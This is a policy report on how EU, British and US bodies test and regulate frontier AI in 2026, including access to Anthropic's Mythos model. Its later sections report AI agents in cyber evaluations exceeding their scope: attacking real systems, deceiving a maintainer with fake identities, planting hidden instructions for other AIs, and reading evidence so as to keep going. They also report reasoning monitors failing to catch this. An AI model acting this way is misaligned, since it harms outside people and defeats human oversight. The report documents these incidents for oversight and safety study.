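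The contractors for the first five lots have similar tasks. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a harm could occur, and turn the results into scenarios and thresholds. They then build new tests that only the Commission will hold, fit existing public tests into the same scheme, and write a standard procedure and a reporting template. They also brief officials regularly on new models, incidents and elicitation methods. The Office can order more complicated work, such as red-teaming or an uplift study, separately.

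The list includes thresholds, which the British tests of 2024 did not have. A regulator needs them more than an adviser does, because a company will want to know why one score led to an investigation and another didn't.

FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) says that the first lot will take three years. At the advertised sum, that is about €600,000 a year for six organisations. This should pay for good question sets and some expert red-teaming, but one uplift study with hundreds of participants could use up most of a year's money. Technopolis Group began work on sociotechnical risks in January 2026 and will continue until the end of 2028. The contractors therefore had about seven months before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, which is not long to agree on risk models, build private tests and check that they measure what they should.

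Some specialists work for more than one government. SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from CAISI, the American unit (SecureBio, 2026). UK AISI paid SaferAI about £64,000 to review its risk assessment methods, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the British procurement site. Sharing contractors makes results easier to compare across borders, but it also makes the three governments more likely to overlook the same thing.

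### The panel of sixty

The AI Act gives the Office another source of expertise, a scientific panel of independent experts that can raise an alarm. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve for two years and can be reappointed. They may not work for an AI provider, as employees or under contract, in a way that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths must come from the Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of those 30 countries gets at least one member if it has a suitable applicant, so up to half the seats can depend on nationality.

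The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began. According to the University of Cambridge, the 60 include three current and two former members of one of its research centres, which suggests the field is small.

The panel advises on which models carry systemic risk and how to test them, and helps national authorities that ask for support. Its strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert". According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), it can do this when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class but the Commission has not put it there. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but a model below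 that threshold can qualify because of its abilities or reach.

An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 votes when the panel is full. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information first, so a decision may take longer.

The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from a provider. The rapporteur, who leads the task, needs the support of a third of the panel (20 members) and must show that the task can't be done without the documents. The Office can refuse. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and two contributors may read what the provider sends. Most members voting on an alert will therefore probably rely on public evidence and whatever their colleagues are free to tell them.

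Panel members can start work on an alert whenever they like, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. An expert who suspects that the Office has missed something must investigate in their own time, then persuade 30 busy colleagues to agree. The panel's voting rules may include a silence procedure, in which failing to object counts as consent. That would help, but alerts will probably still be rare.

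### What the Code asks of a developer

The AI Act states providers' duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 explains them in detail. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting, which had more than 1,000 participants. The Code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for a provider to show that it complies with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

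A signatory first writes a framework and sends it to the AI Office. This standing document explains how the company looks for systemic risks, how much risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. For each model, the company must then examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first four lots of the tender cover the same subjects. The company's testers must put enough effort into elicitation to match what a realistic attacker could manage. With some exceptions, the company must also bring in external evaluators.

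The company puts the results in a model report, which it must normally give the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report describes the model and the tests, includes samples of the model's answers, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. If something later undermines those reasons, the company must update the report. It must also tell the Office about serious incidents. The first notice is due within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm.

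The chapter does not require a company to give the AI Office its model before release, or to wait for the Office to approve the report. Under the Code, the Office may first learn the details of a model on the day of release, from the company's own account. UK AISI, by contrast, has no legal powers but has often tested a model weeks before the public could use it.

Coverage of agents is weak because the drafters finished before companies began selling agents on a large scale. The European Commission has pointed to the tender's lot on testing agents and to passages of the safety chapter that apply to them, but it calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary".

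By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the others were small firms whose models fall far below the systemic-risk threshold, so the safety chapter affected only a few of the 27. Elon Musk's xAI signed only that chapter, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers were also missing from the Commission's list that summer.

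Meta refused to sign the Code but still has the same duties under the Act as Google, which signed it. Meta must show in some other way that it meets them. The Commission warned that companies outside the Code could expect more requests for information.

### A year of asking

The duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For the year in between, it proposed that the AI Office and the signatories resolve issues informally. If a signatory had not yet implemented every commitment, the Office would treat it as acting in good faith.

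During that year officials could ask a provider for its test results or for access to a model, and the provider could refuse. Virkkunen implied this when she said in her answer to Müller that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory" in August. Europe therefore had a voluntary system much like Britain's, except that everyone knew when it would end. Because the officials would have legal powers over it in 2026, a company had some reason to help them in 2025, but it also had to be careful about what it put in writing.

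The delay also helped the Office. It had no contractors until around the start of 2026 and no panel until that June, so it would have struggled to use its powers if they had taken effect in August 2025.

### From a test result to a decision

Suppose that, once the powers are in force, a company releases a model and reports that it gives a beginner very little help in growing a dangerous virus. A few weeks later, one of the Commission's contractors tests the model on a private set of biology questions and gets far better answers than the report suggests. The next steps might be as follows, though the handover between the two units is inferred from their stated jobs.

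1. The contractor sends the result to the AI Safety unit, using the standard template so that the unit can see exactly how the test was run.
2. The AI Safety unit repeats the test and compares it with the company's. The difference may come from better prompting, a change to the model after the report, or a mistake by the contractor. Up to this point the matter is purely technical, and the unit may drop it.
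3. The scientific panel can step in if its members have their own evidence and think the Office is moving too slowly. The Office does not need an alert in order to act, but an alert obliges it to decide.
4. The Regulation and Compliance unit takes over the legal side. The Office may first talk to the company about its internal tests and safeguards. If that fails, the unit drafts a formal request for information, with technical questions from the safety unit, and the Commission issues it.
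5. If the answers don't settle the matter, the Commission can order an evaluation of the model. Its own staff may do the work, or it may appoint outside experts, including members of the panel. It must check that this does not compromise any other task those members have for the panel.
6. The Commission decides what the company has to do. It can ask for better safeguards, or restrict the model or remove it from the European market, and it can impose fines. The company can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts.

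If the case began with an alert, the Office must also inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it uses any of these powers. The Board cannot veto the action at that stage, but a government that wants to protect a national company would hear about it early.

The testers have less influence at each step. In the second step, a specialist in the safety unit can effectively end the case by finding a flaw in the test. By the sixth, the specialist's finding is one part of a file that also covers the company's legal arguments, proportionality and, perhaps, relations with Washington. The commissioners, who are politicians, make the final decision.

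### Testers and enforcers under one roof

In Britain, the institute could only report the same result to the developer and to ministers, and ministers could not order the company to withdraw the model because of it. The institute's testers do have unusually direct access to the top of government. In *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, Markson (2025) reported that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, would divide her time between the institute and Downing Street and report directly to the prime minister. The European safety unit's testers are several layers of management below a commissioner.

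Britain has also become less strict about separating AI testing from AI promotion. The government's page for the post of *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists one official, Oliver Ilott, as responsible for both "AI opportunities" and the institute. Similarly, one head at the AI Office is in charge of safety, enforcement and several units that promote AI.

The American testers at CAISI, who work inside a standards body, are further from any decision to act against a company, because that power lies with other parts of the government. CAISI's findings can influence those agencies, but no set procedure leads from a bad test result to an order.

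A large advantage of the European arrangement is that a provider risks a fine or the loss of a market if it ignores a serious finding. Having both units in one organisation should also make each better at its job. The lawyers can ask a colleague whether a company's explanation makes technical sense, and the testers learn which measurements would help prove a breach.

Developers have reason to be less candid with the EU unit, because a list of known faults like the one Anthropic gave the British and American testers in 2025 could become evidence against the company in Brussels. A formal request gets around an outright refusal, but people tend to answer only the questions it contains, and the most useful things testers hear are often things nobody knew to ask about.

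The Commission could try to separate the safety unit from the compliance unit, for example by letting the safety unit withhold what it learns in informal talks. This might restore some trust, but it would give up much of the benefit of having the units together, and it would be hard to defend if officials had known about a dangerous fault and done nothing.

Sharing some of the work with Britain is a more promising idea. Thurnherr and colleagues suggested that UK AISI could lead on new testing methods while the AI Office focused on standardising them and fitting them into regulation. They also thought the two should stay separate where a test involves sensitive information or special access to a model. That seems right, since developers would tell UK AISI less if they expected the information to reach a regulator in Brussels.

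Before August 2026 the AI Office had not used its enforcement powers, so there was little direct evidence of how much they would discourage developers from being candid with it. One episode that spring suggested they would have some effect. After withholding its Mythos model from the Office, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the Union's cyber security agency, which does not enforce the AI Act.

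## Who was allowed to test Claude Mythos (spring and summer 2026)

For nearly two months before Anthropic made its offer to ENISA, no EU body had any prospect of testing Mythos. Anthropic announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but kept it off general sale because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, got access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and patch vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model. Outside the United States, only the British institute got access, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos*.

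The companies in Project Glasswing wanted access to Mythos for defence, while UK AISI wanted to measure how dangerous it was. European officials had reason to want it for both purposes. ENISA later surveyed firms that run IT systems for other organisations, and 45% of them took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems (Help Net Security, *EU cyber scores look healthy, but 45% of surveyed IT providers take*, 2026). Delays that long leave firms badly exposed to a model that can find a flaw in hours.

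### What the British testers found

The institute first tested Mythos on its capture-the-flag challenges. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges. No model could complete a challenge at that level before April 2025.

Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across several machines. The institute had therefore built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network. The simulated attack has 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimated that it would take a human 20 hours.

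Mythos had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos was still making progress as it approached the token limit, so the institute expected that it would have done better with a higher one.

Mythos could not complete the institute's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office systems before reaching the industrial ones, so the result doesn't show how well it would attack them.

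In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Claude Mythos completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten, matching the April score of Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general sale.

Within weeks, the April results no longer described the latest version of the model, which was still called Mythos. A body that negotiated for months to test it could expect the model to have changed by the time it got access.

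The institute was also running out of tests that were hard enough. It uses a separate set of shorter cyber tasks to estimate the longest task, measured in an expert's working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November 2025 estimate. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both did much better than either trend predicted.

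How much better is unclear, because the set has only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos solved all six every time, so the set can't measure how much harder a task it could manage. Mythos achieved this even though the institute allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep the scores comparable with those of older models. The durations are also uncertain, since the institute had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

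### How much ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often Mythos would complete the attack if it kept trying. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. If *n* is the number of attempts, *p̂* the share that succeeded and *z* = 1.96, the limits of the interval are

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

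For the April result, *p̂* = 0.3 and *n* = 10. The part in square brackets is 0.492 ± 0.343 and the divisor is 1.384, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For the May result, *p̂* = 0.6, the part in brackets is 0.792 ± 0.359, and the interval runs from about 31% to 83%. (The more familiar margin of error, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), works badly with so few attempts. For a model that succeeded once in ten, it would put the lower limit below zero.)

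The two intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so both versions could have the same success rate. A more direct calculation is also inconclusive. The two versions had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, and if they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the April version could not, and this is better evidence of improvement. The newer version was probably stronger, but the scores on The Last Ones do not show by how much, and they do not establish that Mythos had become twice as good in a month.

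The same caution applies to the tie between GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos. Each succeeded in three of ten attempts, but one could still be several times more reliable than the other.

The uncertainty matters for judging the danger. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries three times has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is about 29% at the lower limit of the April interval and about 94% at the upper limit.

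More attempts would narrow the interval. Thirty successes in 100 would put the rate between about 22% and 40%, though 100 attempts could use up to ten billion tokens. But more attempts wouldn't make the network more realistic. The attacker starts inside the network, which has no active defenders and lacks defensive tools that real networks often have, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but couldn't be sure about well-defended ones. It planned new ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

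### Meetings in Brussels

While the institute tested and retested Mythos, the Commission talked to Anthropic about it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the two had held "four to five meetings" by the time of a press briefing in May. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman for digital affairs, called the exchanges good but said it was too early to speculate about access. He avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested the model.

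OpenAI, meanwhile, had approached the Commission and offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Regnier welcomed the offer and said a similar result in the talks with Anthropic would be ideal. The Commission had not decided who would use OpenAI's model. Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital directorate, DG Connect, including its cybersecurity staff, as possible recipients.

Journalists also asked how the Commission would keep such a model from people who might misuse it. Regnier said it would take the necessary precautions but gave no details. A company would probably have wanted to know more before deciding whether to hand over its best tool for breaking into computers.

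Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos after a meeting in San Francisco in late May, and the Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June. The terms were still open. Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* reported that it was unsettled what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model. If ENISA ran Mythos on its own networks for defence, it might show Anthropic where those networks are weak. A test on an artificial range, like the British one, avoids most of this problem.

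### The American restriction

Weeks after the offer, while talks on terms continued, the American government barred Anthropic from giving the model to foreigners. It had lifted the ban by 7 July, when the Spanish news agency EFE described it in *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas para acceder*, carried by Swissinfo.

Other accounts differ on how the episode ended. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that the White House restricted foreign access to Mythos and Fable, another powerful Anthropic model, and later eased the restrictions, but that foreign institutions' access to Mythos still "remained in limbo". Even if the formal ban has been lifted, a company may well hesitate to sign an agreement with a foreign agency just after its own government has shown that it can block one.

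It is unclear whether the restriction interrupted British testing. A ban on access for foreigners, read literally, would have covered both the British institute and ENISA. ENISA had no contract to enforce, and its dispute would have been with the US government anyway.

### The plan of 7 July

In July the Commission responded with an Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence. In it, the Commission complained that access to the models with the strongest cyber abilities increasingly depended on non-European actors and decisions. It accepted that security could justify restricting a model, but objected that the companies' criteria for choosing who got access were often unclear, which was a fair description of Project Glasswing from the EU's perspective.

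Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan* lists nine main actions for 2026 and 2027. Three of them concern access and testing:

- a European "blueprint" for structured access to advanced AI for cybersecurity, which the Commission would write in coordination with ENISA by the end of 2026
- a secure platform for testing AI with advanced cyber abilities, which ENISA and the Joint Research Centre would develop in the same period
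- an EU facility for evaluating AI models, with cybersecurity as a required subject, in 2027.

The blueprint is the part of the plan that responds most directly to the Mythos affair. It would set common criteria for access by EU institutions, national authorities, cybersecurity firms, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ παρουσιάζει σχέδιο δράσης για AI και κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026). The Commission also wanted contingency measures in case a company allowed only limited access or withdrew it. The Commission's summary of the plan, last updated on 24 November, still described the blueprint as future work, though that update may have been minor.

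The testing platform would help banks, hospitals, energy companies and similar organisations safely try out AI for their own defence in simulated networks. The evaluation facility would support the AI Office by strengthening outside assessments of what models can do. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* says the aim is to evaluate models before they go on the European market, which the British institute already does by agreement.

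EFE wrote that Brussels wanted to "force" companies to follow its rules on access, but the plan could not do that by itself. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the plan would bring no new legislation, and The Record noted that it therefore had no legal force. It had no new money either, according to Infobae's *Bruselas creará una plataforma para poner a prueba el riesgo de modelos* (2026), so the €200 million the Commission mentioned for AI and cybersecurity would come from existing programmes. Companies could ignore the blueprint's criteria unless the Commission could tie them to a duty in the AI Act.

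Still, common criteria could save time. Much of the delay over Mythos came from bargaining about the type and scope of ENISA's access, and the next negotiation could start from a standard set of terms. The facility planned for 2027 would also help by giving developers a specific place to send a model and a named group of people to run the tests.

### What the EU bodies got

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to selected partners in June. ENISA had waited more than three months for access after the offer, and five months after the first announcement of Mythos. It did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had also kept from the British institute.

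By the same date, OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

The table shows what access officials or the testers themselves have confirmed.

| Model | UK AISI | ENISA | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Tested, including a newer version in May | Offer in late May, no confirmed test | No confirmed access |
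| Mythos 5 (June) | Tested | Testing by 10 September | No confirmed access |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | No access at release | No access | No confirmed access |
| GPT-5.5 and its cyber version | Tested GPT-5.5 | Possible recipient of the cyber version in May | Possible recipient of the cyber version in May |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Tested before release | Access by 10 September | No confirmed access |

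The AI Office may still have learned something from ENISA's tests. The office is part of DG Connect, and Pisonero Hernández reported that ENISA supports that directorate and its cybersecurity unit. Whether ENISA may share what it learns from Mythos depends on its terms with Anthropic, which are not public.

ENISA has since tested models from other developers. In October, ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026) reported that the agency was examining how well the French company Mistral's models could find, repair and exploit vulnerabilities. ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, also confirmed tests of Chinese open-weight models on the agency's own secure systems, according to *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site Webtekno.

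These tests had not yet changed ENISA's official rating of the EU's cyber threat level, which its 2026 assessment left at "substantial" for the two years to July 2026. Help Net Security reported that the rating did not yet account for AI because the agency was still working out AI's effect.

### Why London and not Brussels

Anthropic declined to comment on ENISA's access in September, so its reasons can only be inferred. Any explanation also has to account for why OpenAI, which was dealing with the same European officials in the same weeks, made an offer without months of lobbying.

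The British institute's technical record probably mattered a lot in April. The institute had a finished range, results for earlier models to compare with, and staff who had been testing Anthropic's models since 2024. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's commentary, says the institute had run the same cyber tests since 2023 and could compare Mythos directly with older systems. This is true only of the easier challenges. The institute had kept adding more difficult tests, and its published results for the harder challenges covered only models from August 2025 onwards.

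The AI Office had far less to offer. It was still short of technical staff, and ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reported only in November that the Office had chosen a group to work on cyber risks. The consultancy Capgemini leads the group, which also includes Wavestone, another consultancy, and LNE, France's national measurement laboratory. They will build evaluation tools and carry out assessments on request, which matches the cyber-attack lot of the Commission's tender. If Anthropic had given the AI Office the model in April, the Office would have had few means of testing it.

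A thin record did not deter OpenAI, though its decision may have been easier than Anthropic's. EFE described GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's most advanced ChatGPT model, so the company was offering a cyber version of a product it already sold, while Anthropic was trying to keep Mythos within a small group. OpenAI could also expect to compare well with a rival that was saying no.

Security at the evaluator's premises is a reasonable concern with a model like Mythos. The British institute can call on the intelligence services, while the Commission could not yet explain in May how it would protect a model. But ENISA received Mythos 5 before the secure testing platform was due, so Anthropic must have found some other arrangement acceptable. British premises did not guarantee safety either, since agents in the institute's own tests acted against real people and organisations that summer.

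Ties between governments explain some of the delay, but they don't explain the original choice of testers very well. Britain and the United States have had a testing partnership since April 2024, which may have made Anthropic more comfortable sharing a dangerous model. But nothing public shows that the US government chose the first testers, and the American restriction came only after Anthropic had made its offer to ENISA. By September the White House was also asking companies to withhold new models from the British, so being a close ally did not protect the institute's access for long.

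Anthropic may have dealt with ENISA because it feared a regulator, since ENISA could learn about the model but couldn't fine its developer. It may also have chosen ENISA because Mythos worried people mainly for its cyber abilities, and ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency. OpenAI's offer, which included the AI Office among its possible recipients, suggests that developers won't always avoid that office. The public evidence doesn't show whether fear of a regulator influenced Anthropic's decision.

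Until its enforcement powers began on 2 August, the Commission also could not compel Anthropic to give access, so Anthropic could take as long as it liked over the terms. ENISA got access less than six weeks after the powers took effect. That timing suggests that the powers helped, but the Americans had eased their restriction by then and the talks had been going on since spring, so ENISA might have got access anyway. The mere existence of the powers had not been enough to get any EU body access to Mythos 5.1.

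## When tests reached real systems (July to October 2026)

The British institute was already testing Mythos 5 while ENISA waited for it. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of those tests affected people who had nothing to do with them. AI agents working on a cyber exercise went onto the live internet, and one tried to get malicious code into a public software project. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar failures of their own that month. Testers, who had mostly worried about what a model might do after its release, now also had to worry about what it might do during testing.

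### The British exercise of 25 to 28 July

The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an older one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or about 3%, and the other five models never did in a combined 44 runs. The difference between the models is probably real, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and account details that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's long effort. A normal margin of error assumes independent runs, so it would make the 21% look more precise than it is.

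During that long effort, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also tried to send harmful files to real people and to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems. The institute found no resulting harm, but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

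On the morning of 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its research systems. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The institute had no monitoring designed to track the evaluation as it ran.

Two deliberate choices, both common practice, made the incident possible. Staff had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a capable human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents therefore did not need to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separates them from the institute's other systems, and Scientific American reported that none did. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered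 quickly enough as models improved.

The instructions were also at fault. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its scope. The institute thought near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but some agents also broke rules when their instructions were correct. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the internet in this way or to deceive people.

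The institute had already had a warning from an earlier cyber test, which it described in a post on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions. A configuration mistake had made the test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, setting off a security alert. The institute responded by making its own systems more secure. Judging by what came next, it saw the episode mainly as a danger to itself rather than to outsiders.

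The exercise is weak evidence about how models behave in ordinary use. The agents had been given a hacking task, and the public cannot buy the models in the configurations that AISI tested. Ten runs under these conditions can't show how often a model would do such things elsewhere, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. The results matter more for AI companies, whose researchers also run capable agents with fewer safeguards than customers get.

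### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) says that the models were looking for solutions to the benchmark and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the evaluation infrastructure. The models escaped their test environment, which did not happen in the British case.

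Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and later a fourth, from January. Anthropic said one outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

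Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester disclosed incidents on 4 August, the same day as the British institute. Two days later, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet through a configuration mistake in a contractor's test. No single precaution would have prevented all of these incidents, because some testers opened an internet connection on purpose, others opened one by accident, and OpenAI's models got online without a tester opening one.

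Anthropic's search for further cases shows how hard they are to count. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) but missed the set containing the January incident. Its second scan covered about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found nothing else as serious.

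The company also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same evidence without the preceding context.

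Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what it had said. The same doubt applies to the British case. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes written reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, was probably real. The agent still appears to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

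### New rules for running tests

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July, as it described in a post on 31 August. The halt evidently did not cover the British exercise, which was running Mythos 5 two days later. When the evaluations resumed, outside partners had to meet new requirements before they could run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, the non-profit evaluator, for an independent investigation of its incidents. The agreement gave METR an initial eight weeks, wide access to transcripts, and permission to hear confidential information from staff.

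UK AISI planned to have METR, a private evaluator, review its incident too. Staff at the institute now have to justify internet access for each test, whereas cyber tests previously had it by default. The institute is building controls over what an agent can reach, and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It also began to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and said that work remained.

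Tighter containment makes some results harder to interpret. An agent without internet access can't download a tool as a real attacker would, so a failure may reflect the restriction rather than the model's ability.

OpenAI came to a similar view of the risk after GPT-6 Astra reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber abilities. OpenAI wrote that safeguards for such a model must address both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself, during development as well as before release.

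### The ten American practices

On 16 October, the American agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST's testing unit, CAISSI, developed the document with the NSA and CISA and drew on its own experience of running secure tests.

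The document covers "SI control incidents", SI being the Trump administration's term for AI. In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that undermine the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the AI system is the source of these incidents, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The definition excludes cases where an outsider hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, because the document counts the agent's actions as instructed. It also defines near-misses as events that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident.

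The practices cover five phases. The table is based on the National Law Review's account and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

| Phase | Practices | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Give agents only the access they need. Let them reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway. Expect them to find mistakes in the set-up. Bring in outside auditors, and start only when senior leaders accept the risk. |
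| Detect | 3 and 4 | Define what each agent may do. Monitor its reasoning, its actions and the network, and keep it away from the logs. Place "canaries", which reveal an agent that has strayed. Attack the monitors to see whether they hold. |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. Preserve the model and the logs. Have people check the key facts, along with models from a different family. Cancel any passwords or keys the agent obtained. |
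| Recover | 7 | Rebuild from verified copies. Confirm that the controls work, for instance by replaying the incident. Record the remaining risk. |
| Report | 8, 9 and 10 | Tell the people affected. Meet any legal duty to report. Share incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, and inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate. |

Much of this advice applies to the summer's incidents. A list of approved addresses would have stopped most of what the British agents did. A defined scope would have helped Anthropic, because none of its prompts had stated which systems the model could attack. Anthropic also found that its new after-the-fact monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Using a monitor from another company, in line with the advice to check facts with a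 different family of models, might make this error less likely, though that needs testing.

The practices call for operators to warn people affected by an agent's unauthorised actions, but offer those people little help in protecting themselves. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion piece in TechRadar by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the practices for addressing only organisations that train or run agents. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this subject, but the gap is real. By the article's count, four developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. The practices also leave out monitoring of the accounts and access keys through which a deployed agent acts.

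No agency enforces the practices, though the National Law Review expects them to be used to judge whether a company acted reasonably. NIST plans to update its general incident-response guidance and may add a part on AI systems that cause harm through misuse or malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

The British institute next tested this behaviour entirely in simulation. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, it gave the model a security task with the cyber classifiers off and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported in September that Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in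 none.

The percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If those were the counts, chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap between Astra and Sol.

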